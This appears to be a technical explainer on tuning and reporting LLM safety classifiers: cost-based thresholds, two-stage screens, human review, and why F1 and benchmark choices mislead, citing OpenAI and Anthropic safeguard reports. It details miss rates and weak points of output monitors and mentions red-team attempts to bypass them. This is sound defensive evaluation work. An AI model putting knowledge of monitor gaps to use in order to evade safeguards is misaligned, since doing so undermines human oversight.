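For the most dangerous topics, the same rule can justify a much lower threshold. Suppose one in a million missed answers about pathogens led to $10 billion of damage. The average miss would then cost $10,000, and if a false alarm cost $1, the threshold would be about 0.0001.

Nobody can estimate the one-in-a-million figure well, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI turned on its safeguards against biological harm for GPT-5's reasoning model without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards for OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards, though they also inconvenience harmless users somewhat. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects the safeguards for a still more capable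 model to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

False alarms also do harm in these fields. Some of the people who ask about software exploits are the ones who fix them, and blocking their work can leave systems open to attack. OpenAI runs separate access programs for vetted security and biology researchers partly for this reason.

OpenAI's safeguards also fall well short of zero misses. On a deliberately difficult test set of prompts and responses, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The company also relies on the model's refusals and on action against accounts. It argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, which would make a single miss less serious. Caution therefore seems to justify a very low threshold on a few topics, but not on everything.

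### How the test set changes the apparent trade-off

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how much the choice of harmful examples matters. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for a question the developer chooses. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used it to screen prompts before a small LLM answered them. They tested it on two harmful sets, AdvBench and the unsafe half of XSTest, and one safe set, also from XSTest.

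| Jev threshold | AdvBench prompts answered (of 520) | XSTest unsafe prompts answered (of 200) | XSTest safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 349 | 178 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 0.765 | 4 | 29 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 hardly affected the results on AdvBench but nearly doubled the number of unsafe XSTest prompts that got an answer. AdvBench prompts had an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold caught them, while the unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.87. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that a high threshold has no downside.

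The best threshold also depended on what the researchers measured. For classifying prompts, F1 on the harmful class peaked at a threshold of 0.60. For the whole system, macro F1 over the harmful and safe classes peaked at a threshold of 0.74. One likely reason is that the LLM refused some harmful prompts itself, so the screen could let more through. Macro F1 also favors a higher threshold because it gives the smaller safe class as much weight as the harmful one. Neither kind of F1 accounts for how bad each error is, so neither peak is the right threshold for an operator who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

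A tuned threshold may also do worse on new data. The researchers chose one that refused at most 10% of safe prompts in part of the data, but it refused 14 of the 100 safe prompts in the rest. With so few prompts, chance could explain the difference.

### A threshold for each harm category

Moving a single threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Operators can improve this tradeoff in several ways, and the simplest is to set a separate threshold for each category of harm. The operator estimates how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss in each category, then applies the cost rule to each estimate. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms for weapons, 19 for self-harm and 1 for profanity, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.50. The operator then accepts many false alarms about weapons without also blocking every mild insult.

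Separate thresholds for each harm can let through a response that should be flagged. Suppose a classifier that assigns one label gives a response 0.006 for weapons, 0.30 for profanity and 0.694 for safe. Neither harm reaches its threshold, but letting the response through has an expected cost of 0.006 × 99 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.89, compared with 0.694 for flagging it. The operator can avoid this by adding up the expected costs of missing each harm and flagging the response if the total exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm.

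Each category also needs its own calibration data, and having more settings makes mistakes more likely. For example, *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) describes a filter with a blocking threshold of 0.5 in "mild" mode and 0.8 in "strict" mode, so the strict mode blocks less.

### A sensitive screen followed by a stronger check

In a two-stage design, a fast classifier screens every response at a low threshold. Anything it flags goes to a slower, more accurate classifier, which makes the final decision and can also name the harm. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

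In an invented example, 10,000 responses include 100 harmful ones:

| | Screen alone | Screen and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 98 | 95 |
| Misses | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 990 | 30 |
| Caught responses with the right category | 60 | 88 |
| Share of flags with the right category | 5.5% | 70% |

The second check runs only on the 1,088 responses that the screen flagged. It removes 960 false alarms and raises the number of correct categories from 60 to 88. Because the screen missed two harmful responses, even a perfect second check could catch only 98. If the screen costs 1 unit per response and the second check costs 10, using both costs 20,880 units, compared with 100,000 for running the second check on every response.

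The second check also clears three harmful responses that the screen had flagged. It prevents 960 false alarms, or 320 for each extra miss, so it is worth having only if one miss does less harm than 320 false alarms. For a more dangerous category, the operator could lower the second threshold or have a person review the responses that the second check clears.

Anthropic's system for its Claude models shows how little compute this design can need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers read the response together with the prompt and give binary labels. In the first two-stage version, the screen used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The screen therefore accounted for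 about 77% of the total compute, so most of the remaining savings had to come from reducing the compute it used.

The final version replaced the screen with a linear probe on Claude's activations, which takes almost no compute to run. When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Compute relative to the previous generation | Share of live traffic refused |
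|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate prompt and response classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and response together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe as the screen | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system used about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05% of all queries, so fewer than one in 100 escalations led to a refusal. An earlier published version had refused 0.38%. *Exstill* (2026) describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, including correct refusals.

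In the first two-stage version, the researchers set the screen to flag "the vast majority" of examples from internal attack tests, but not all. For the final version, testers made about 198,000 attempts to get around the system and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that the design works, but it doesn't measure how many harms the probe lets through in ordinary traffic.

GPT-5.6 has a similar design with a category step. Fast classifiers look for conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides which part of OpenAI's list of threats a response falls under. OpenAI reports recall only for the whole system, so a reader can't tell whether the fast classifiers or the reasoning model missed the 19.4% of cyber cases that went undetected. Separate figures for each stage would show which one to improve.

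Another version sends only uncertain cases to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues accepted their probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to an LLM. The combination had a lower weighted error than either model alone, although the error bars were wide.

The uncertain range can cover too many items when the threshold is low. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) defined the range as a margin on either side of each threshold. For toxic content the threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 covered every score from 0 to 0.30. Most items went to the last stage, and the average delay was 75 milliseconds, up from 59 with a margin of 0.05.

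### Human review of uncertain cases

An operator can also use the cost rule to decide when to ask a person to review a response. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 100 and a review costs 0.5, the values Lan and colleagues use as an illustration. Let p be the probability that the response is harmful. If the reviewer is always right, review has a lower expected cost than letting the response through when p is above 0.005, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when p is below 0.5. The operator should therefore let through responses with p below 0.005, block those with p above 0.5 and send the rest to review.

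Review queues grow quickly. If 3% of a million daily responses fall in that range and each takes 30 seconds to read, the operator needs 250 hours a day to review them. Users also have to wait for these responses unless the product shows them before review and removes the harmful ones later.

A review queue can be pointless if the reviewer is weak. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer was an LLM set to miss as few attacks as possible. On the data used to set its threshold, it blocked 98.6% of harmless inputs, so using it was little better than blocking everything. On the main test, the combined system reached a 1% miss rate only after sending over 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and it still blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs.

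Those systems average about 1.35 to 1.39 per input under their own cost formula. Blocking every input would have averaged only 0.12, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. The result is therefore a poor guide to costs in live traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

Reviewing uncertain cases also does little about confident mistakes. Hu calculated the error rates that would remain if people reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% on the unreviewed half, but OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 24.7% of those items. An operator who wants to find confident misses also has to review a random sample of low-scoring responses.

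Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate model to predict when an LLM moderator's decision is wrong. They studied content moderation rather than chatbot answers. A person reviews a decision when its predicted chance of being right falls below a threshold, which they chose to minimize costs on held-out data. They estimated that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an undetected error.

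With a calibrated prediction and a perfect reviewer, review should be worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 64%. But the printed formula subtracts the cost of every error that review catches and also adds the cost of every error it misses. This counts errors twice and lowers the break-even point to 32%, which makes review look more worthwhile than it is.

### Milder actions than blocking

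An operator can also make each false alarm less disruptive. With GPT-5.6, the text on the user's screen pauses while a second check runs, then continues if the answer is harmless. A user whose request was blocked can retry it on a less capable model. For Astra, OpenAI says a ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action before the task continues, but the same task would stop if it came through the API. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, which leaves most users unaffected.

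A milder action has its own place in the cost rule. Suppose a miss costs 99 and wrongly blocking a response costs 1. Sending a harmless request to a weaker model costs 0.1, and doing the same with a harmful one still allows a tenth of the harm. The cheapest action then depends on p:

| Probability of harm | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Let the response through |
| 0.1% to 8.3% | Use the weaker model |
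| Above 8.3% | Block |

The weaker model lets the product act on more responses while blocking fewer of them. Without it, the operator would have to block every response above 1%. The benefit depends on how much less harmful the weaker model's answers are than the original responses. If they were equally dangerous, retrying would be no safer than letting the original response through.

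## Reporting the trade-off so that others can judge it

An operator who knows a classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate can apply the cost rule to it. Many developers instead lead with an F1 score, often averaged over several test sets, and nobody can recover the two error rates from that number.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it doesn't count the safe responses that a classifier correctly lets through, as *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out. A classifier that catches 90 of 100 harmful responses and raises 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.90, whether the test set has 20 safe responses and the classifier has blocked half of them, or it has 10,000 and the classifier has blocked one in 1,000.

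This can make a large increase in false alarms look like progress. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 prompts with binary labels, and scored the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in both loose and strict mode. The false alarm rates and balanced accuracies below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of safe items let through.

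| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (loose mode) | 46.8% | 6.9% | 0.613 | 0.70 |
| Unsafe (strict mode) | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.756 | 0.69 |

Harsh and colleagues cite the 14-point rise in F1 as a reason to use strict mode, but in that mode the guard flags nearly half of the safe prompts. Some of those false alarms are probably borderline text, because all the safe prompts come from one collection labeled by an automated toxicity scorer.

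F1 also doesn't let the operator choose how much each error counts, because a miss and a false alarm each add one to its denominator. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. With such scores, a threshold of t is the right choice when a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.90 would therefore flag at 0.45, which treats a miss as about 1.2 times as bad. If the best F1 is 0.50, the threshold is 0.25 and a miss counts three times as much. The weighting depends on the classifier and the test data, not on the operator's view of the harm. An operator who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad wants a threshold of 0.01, which would maximize F1 only for a classifier whose best F1 is 0.02.

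Switching to another single number doesn't remove the problem. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges, classifiers that label other models' responses, on a test set of 1,000 items, 83 of them harmful.

| | Harmful items caught (of 83) | False alarms (of 917) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

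Judge A catches 16 more harmful items and raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than four false alarms. Judge B has the higher F1. Collot and colleagues call Judge A the right choice, which makes sense for their purpose of comparing how often different models break a policy. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by a factor, the judge's recall minus its false alarm rate, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as this factor. An operator who blocks responses may weigh errors differently from balanced accuracy, which on this test set counts one miss as much as 11 false alarms because there are 11 safe items for each harmful one.

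The last problem is prevalence. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a general formula, which for recall r, false alarm rate f and prevalence p comes to

F1 = 2rp / (p + rp + f(1 − p))

A program that flags everything has a recall and a false-positive rate of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of responses that are harmful. It scores 0.73 on BeaverTails, where 57.4% of the responses are harmful, and 0.29 on WildGuardTest, where 16.7% are. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier can't tell harmful items from safe ones at all, flagging everything gives it the highest expected F1, whatever the share of harmful items.

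Of Harsh and colleagues' prompts, 54.7% are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.71. Eight of their 14 guards score lower, but not all eight are useless. DuoGuard is one of them, yet 76% of the prompts it flags are harmful. The comparison mainly shows that indiscriminate flagging gets a high F1 when harmful prompts are common.

Raising the toxicity score above which a prompt is considered harmful reduced the share of prompts counted as harmful from 90.6% to 24.5%, although the guards' verdicts stayed the same.

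| F1 | 90.6% harmful | 54.7% harmful | 24.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |
| Flag everything | 0.951 | 0.707 | 0.394 |

The order of the five guards in the last column is the exact reverse of the order in the first, so a buyer who saw only the first column would pick the guard that ranks lowest in the last column. The paper calls the rankings stable, which is true of recall but not of F1. The reversal is due partly to prevalence and partly to the new labels, which change which prompts count as harmful.

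### The error rates behind HaloGuard 2.0's average

HaloGuard 2.0, the streaming output guard from Lenin and colleagues, has an average F1 of 83.63 over six sets of responses, the highest in their comparison. They also publish both error rates for each set, so readers can see the errors behind the average. The last column is calculated from the prevalence.

| Test set | Responses | Harmful | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
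|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 96.4 | 66.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 21.1% | 17.7% | 81.7 | 71.1 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 83.0 | 72.9 |
| XSTest | 446 | 17.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 85.4 | 29.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 7.9% | 27.0% | 83.5 | 65.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 71.9 | 28.6 |

Across all 12,347 responses, the guard misses 19.5% of the harmful ones and flags 14.3% of the safe ones. An operator who wants to miss no harmful responses would learn much more from those two figures than from the score of 83.63.

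The guard's F1 is almost 12 points higher on Aegis 2.0 than on WildGuardTest, even though it flags 27.0% of the safe responses in Aegis 2.0 and only 4.9% in WildGuardTest. It misses far fewer harms on Aegis 2.0, which offsets the extra false positives, so balanced accuracy is about 83% on both sets. Most of the gap in F1 comes from prevalence, the share of responses that are harmful. If the two sets swapped prevalence and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be 56 on Aegis 2.0 and 80 on WildGuardTest.

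The multilingual version of the guard has an F1 of 83.1 on responses in 17 languages, equal to the English version's, but it makes both kinds of error less than half as often. It misses 7.5% of harmful responses and flags 6.1% of safe ones. Its F1 is no higher because only 16.6% of the multilingual responses are harmful. At the English sets' combined prevalence of 48.5%, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 93. Because the two versions were tested on different data, neither the equal F1 scores nor the lower error rates establish whether one is the better classifier.

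The average is also hard to interpret because each of the six sets counts equally, regardless of its size. HaloGuard 2.0 leads two versions of Qwen3Guard by 0.06 points, but missing one more of the about 78 harmful responses in XSTest would have lowered its average by 0.11 and erased that lead. The lead also comes mostly from SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard 2.0 is 11 points ahead of the next guard. Over the other five sets, it averages 84.0, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 86.3.

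SafeRLHF also shows why a low F1 should be interpreted carefully. Every competing guard scores 70.5 or less on it, below the 71.1 that a program would get by flagging every response. Lenin and colleagues took the guards' scores from reports by other developers, who may have used a different mix of items. Even if the mix was the same, a guard that catches 60% of harmful responses and is right about 85% of its flags would have an F1 of only 70, and few people would replace it with a program that blocks every response.

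### From a test set to live traffic

Harmful responses are much rarer in most products than in these test sets. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is harmful and that HaloGuard 2.0 keeps its combined error rates. In a million responses, it would catch 805 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 142,900 of the safe ones. Its precision would fall from 84% to about 0.6%, and its F1 to about 1%, even though it would be no worse at telling harmful responses from safe ones.

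This is an illustration, not a forecast, because test sets contain many safe responses that look harmful, and the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on an earlier generation of its classifiers, reports a false alarm rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder, specialist exam. If HaloGuard 2.0's false alarm rate fell by the same factor of 17 on ordinary traffic, it would flag about 0.8% of safe responses. Its precision would be 9% and its F1 0.16.

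For half of its flags to be right at the same recall, the guard could flag only one safe response in about 1,240. The six test sets are too small to check a rate that low, because they contain about 6,360 safe responses and a guard that good would wrongly flag about five of them. A developer would need a large sample of ordinary responses to measure it.

### Common formats and what each one hides

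*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) compared guards in a partnership between Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The guards were tested on 7,232 prompts and no responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about output guards.

Its headline number is F1 averaged over three test sets with equal weights. This keeps the largest set, ToxicChat, from dominating, but it also makes the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat. The averaged scores also have very different baselines. A classifier that flags everything would score about 0.13 on ToxicChat, where roughly 7% of the prompts are toxic, and 0.62 on XSTest, where 44% are unsafe.

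Artificial Analysis also plots recall against specificity, the share of safe items a guard lets through. This is a clear improvement, because readers can see which error a guard makes and neither axis depends on prevalence. For clinical tools and child safety, the company advises buyers to look at recall on the harms that matter to them before average F1.

The plot shows each configuration as a single point because the company reduced every answer to "safe" or "unsafe". Readers therefore can't tell whether a guard with high recall and another with high specificity would be equally good if one of them used a different threshold. The scale is also poorly suited to rare harms. Specificities of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on the plot, although the first means ten times as many false alarms.

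HiveTrace, which runs a public leaderboard of guards, defines its error rates over harmful and safe requests. Its score for one dataset is the harmonic mean of recall and specificity:

Score = 2(1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) / [(1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR)]

FPR is the false alarm rate and FNR is the miss rate. A program that flags everything scores zero, and the prevalence of harmful examples doesn't affect the score. By this formula, HaloGuard 2.0 would score 0.81 on both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean over related datasets and the geometric mean over groups of datasets, so a guard can't easily make up for one very bad result with several good ones.

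The score still treats the two errors as interchangeable. A guard that flags 20% of safe items but misses no harmful ones gets 0.89, the same as a guard that misses 20% of harmful items but raises no false alarms. In a million responses with 1,000 harmful ones, the first guard raises 199,800 false alarms and the second misses 200 harms. HiveTrace also plots the two error rates, so a careful reader can tell such guards apart. It doesn't publish sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it warns that small differences in rank may therefore mean nothing.

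Reporting F1 with the miss and false-alarm rates is safer than reporting it alone. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report all three for 18 guards on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, using binary labels. Their results suggest that F1, which they call "a reliable indicator" of correct safety judgments, can mislead. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 have similar F1 scores on final responses (63.4 and 62.9), but Llama Guard 2 raises false alarms at a much higher rate than it misses harm, while Llama Guard 4 does the opposite. An operator could easily find one acceptable and the other unusable. The best guard on final responses, the larger YuFeng-XGuard, misses 10.6% of the harmful ones and flags 14.8% of the safe ones.

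A guard's two error rates describe its performance at only one threshold. Developers can make guards easier to compare by reporting each guard's recall at the same false alarm rate. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning's Razor*, using prompts and responses with binary labels. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B to write out its reasoning before classifying a text. At the default threshold of 0.5, it had a recall of 76.9% and a false alarm rate of 15.3%. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe items, recall fell to 13.8%.

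The same classifier without the reasoning step was less accurate overall, but its recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 40.0%. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes scores toward 0 and 1, so many mistakes get scores as extreme as those of correct answers. In one example, the estimated probability that a safe text was harmful rose from 0.09 to 0.99 during the reasoning. A threshold high enough to remove that false alarm would also miss every harmful text that scores below 0.99. Anyone who ranked the two versions by accuracy alone would pick the wrong one for a product that can tolerate very few false alarms.

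Recall at a fixed false alarm rate can depend on a few items. On XSTest responses, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones at its default threshold and none at a 1% false alarm rate. The version of XSTest that Lenin and colleagues used has about 368 safe responses, so a 1% rate allows only three false alarms. If the set was the same here, four safe responses with very high scores would be enough to bring recall to zero, and one or two of those might be mislabeled. The zero-miss threshold is similarly fragile because it depends on the harmful responses with the lowest scores.

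An operator who wants almost no misses needs the reverse of this measure, the false alarm rate at a fixed recall such as 99%. Chegini and colleagues note that researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs already report the false alarm rate at 95% recall.

A full curve contains all of these points, but it requires a continuous score, and many guards return only a label. For guards that write their verdict as text, *TWGuard* (2026) calculates a precision-recall curve from the probability of the first word. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports only recall, false alarm rate and F1, because commercial services such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails don't return a score. It also objects that nobody has shown these word probabilities to be calibrated. Calibration matters for the cost rule but not for a curve, which depends only on how the scores order the items.

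Curves also seldom show which threshold produces which point, so a reader may not know which threshold the developer uses in the product. On linear axes, every false alarm rate below 1% falls in a thin strip at the left edge of an ROC curve, which is why Chegini and colleagues used a logarithmic axis. The area under a precision-recall curve changes with prevalence, as F1 does. None of these formats shows whether the guard assigned the right harm category.

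### A template, filled in for an invented classifier

A useful report gives the counts a reader needs to calculate everything else. It should begin with the data and the source of each threshold.

| What to report | Invented classifier |
|---|---|
| Input | Complete English responses, with their prompts |
| Test set | 4,000 responses, separate from the training data and from the data behind the thresholds |
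| Prevalence | 25% in the test set (1,000 harmful, 3,000 safe); an estimated 0.1% in live traffic |
| Ordinary threshold | 0.50, the default |
| Low threshold | 0.08, the zero-miss threshold on another set of 600 harmful responses |

The main results follow, at both thresholds. Brackets after a count contain the 95% confidence interval for the rate.

| Result | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
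| Misses among 1,000 harmful responses | 120 (10.1% to 14.2%) | 2 (0.05% to 0.7%) |
| False alarms among 3,000 safe responses | 90 (2.4% to 3.7%) | 840 (26.4% to 29.6%) |
| Flags among 20,000 live responses | 100 (0.4% to 0.6%) | 1,600 (7.6% to 8.4%) |
| Right category, as a share of caught harmful responses | 774 of 880 = 88.0% | 834 of 998 = 83.6% |
| Right category, as a share of all flags | 774 of 970 = 79.8% | 834 of 1,838 = 45.4% |
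| F1 (flagging everything scores 0.40) | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which gives sensible limits even when a count is close to zero. The simpler textbook formula would give a lower limit below zero for the two misses.

Testing on new data matters because a developer who stopped at the 600 responses used to set the threshold would have reported a miss rate of zero. The two misses are unsurprising, since the expected number in 1,000 new harmful responses is about 1.7.

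Results for each category need their own sample sizes:

| Category | Harmful responses | Misses at 0.50 | Misses at 0.08 | Right category, of those caught at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and fraud | 400 | 52 (10% to 17%) | 0 (0% to 1.0%) | 320 of 348 = 92% |
| Violence and hate | 250 | 20 (5% to 12%) | 0 (0% to 1.5%) | 205 of 230 = 89% |
| Drugs | 180 | 27 (11% to 21%) | 1 (0.1% to 3.1%) | 135 of 153 = 88% |
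| Weapons | 130 | 9 (4% to 13%) | 0 (0% to 2.9%) | 100 of 121 = 83% |
| Self-harm | 40 | 12 (18% to 45%) | 1 (0.4% to 12.9%) | 14 of 28 = 50% |

At the ordinary threshold, the classifier misses 12% of harmful responses overall but 30% of those involving self-harm. Half of the self-harm responses it catches get the wrong category, so only 14 of 40 would reach the right team. At the low threshold, it misses one of the 40 self-harm responses. With so few items, the true miss rate could be under 1% or over 12%, so a developer who wants to claim that the classifier is safe for this category has to collect more self-harm responses.

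Results at two thresholds also let a reader calculate how many false alarms come with each extra catch. On the test set, the lower threshold (0.08) catches 118 more harmful responses and raises 750 more false alarms, or about six per extra catch. That ratio applies only where a quarter of the responses are harmful. In live traffic, the lower threshold flags an extra 7.5% of responses, or 75,000 in a million. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and the miss rates hold, about 118 of those extra flags are correct, which means about 635 false alarms per extra catch. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only for an operator who thinks a miss is worse than 635 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms would do better with a threshold in between, or with 0.08 for only the most dangerous categories.

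To find a threshold in between, the operator needs results at more than two points. Many developers can't publish their test responses, because the harmful ones contain dangerous instructions or private information. They can still publish each response's true label and scores without the text, which is enough for an operator to try other thresholds.

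## Checking whether a developer's benchmark score holds elsewhere

A developer can fill in that template honestly and still publish a score that no operator will match. The developer chose the training data, the test sets, the threshold and the competitors' figures, and sometimes decided which of the test's labels were wrong. Each of these choices can raise the score without improving the classifier. An outsider can check some of them from the published report, but others require rerunning the benchmark or asking the developer.

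### Training data built from the test's failures

The most basic problem is that a classifier may have trained on the test items. Lenin and colleagues guarded against this for HaloGuard 2.0 by checking every new training response against all 12,347 test responses and screening for near-copies.

The test sets still shaped the training data. After a first round of training, the team collected the guard's errors on the six benchmarks and on an internal set. They discarded the errors they attributed to the labels, sorted the rest into types and generated new training responses of each type. Average F1 rose from 72.8, which was higher than four of the 17 competing models in their comparison, to 83.6, which was higher than all 17.

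The classifier was trained on the kinds of mistakes that the test counts. This is a sensible way to fix a classifier, and some of the gain is probably general, but the overlap means nobody can tell how much.

The same question applies more strongly to the multilingual version, because its developers built the corrective data from failures on PolyGuardPrompts, the benchmark behind its headline score. Its F1 on responses rose from 64.9 to 83.1, compared with 78.1 for the best competitor in the main comparison. Testing on a held-out random half of the benchmark wouldn't settle whether the score holds elsewhere. Each of the 1,709 conversations appears in 17 languages, so a failure on the Spanish version of a conversation can lead to training data that helps with the Czech one.

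A better check is to leave out a whole benchmark. The developer builds the corrective data from failures on five benchmarks, tests on the sixth, and repeats this for each one. If the developer has recorded which benchmark inspired each generated response, each repeat only requires dropping part of the corpus and retraining. HaloGuard 2.0's second round of training took 62 minutes on two GPUs, so six repeats would take about six hours. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of prompt classifiers by Fomin, which found that ordinary splits inflated the area under the ROC curve by up to 8.4 points compared with leaving out whole datasets.

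A developer's classifier has an advantage on the developer's own benchmark even when the training and test items are fully separate. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data and tested it on responses. Their own benchmark, DynaBench, covers company rules, such as a ban on offering discounts.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's test set | F1 on DynaBench |
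|---|---|---|
| None (the model as released) | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Four public safety datasets, including WildGuard's | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench | 68.0 | 75.4 |

On each test, the version trained on matching data scores highest, by about 12 points on WildGuard and 42 on DynaBench. An operator should therefore ask which reported test sets have a companion training set that the developer used. A score on those sets mainly predicts performance on more data from the same source.

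### Tests that the developer wrote

The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard averages 79.7 over seven test sets, compared with 71.6 for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning first. Without DynaBench, one of the seven sets, GuardReasoner is slightly ahead, with 81.5 to DynaGuard's 81.1. (Averaging the printed scores gives 82.5 and 81.7, so the paper must use a different averaging method, but the order is the same.) The seven-set average is useful to a company that wants to enforce its own rules, but not to one that wants a safety guard.

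A test can also come from the same process as the training data, as Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs of safe and harmful answers do. An early version of their corrective data raised accuracy on the pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The team attributes the gap partly to having used different LLMs to write the safe and harmful answers, which let the guard tell them apart by style. They warn that the pair test favors models trained on their corpus, and they also report the public scores. Other developers should do the same, because an improvement that appears only on a developer's own test may be of little use to others.

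### Prompts that no guard has seen

Public benchmarks circulate for years, and their items can accidentally end up in a guard's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this by comparing accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with accuracy on 145 new ones written for the study. The test used binary labels and included no model responses.

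About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much higher on the public set, even if it has memorized nothing. The last two columns, calculated from each guard's overall accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts, remove this effect. The last column gives a range because the study doesn't report results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

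| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
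| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |

Llama Guard 3 8B catches about the same share of harmful prompts in the public and new sets, so the mix of prompts explains nearly all of its 26-point drop. Qwen3Guard's detection did drop, from 90% of the harmful public prompts to only about a third of the harmful new ones.

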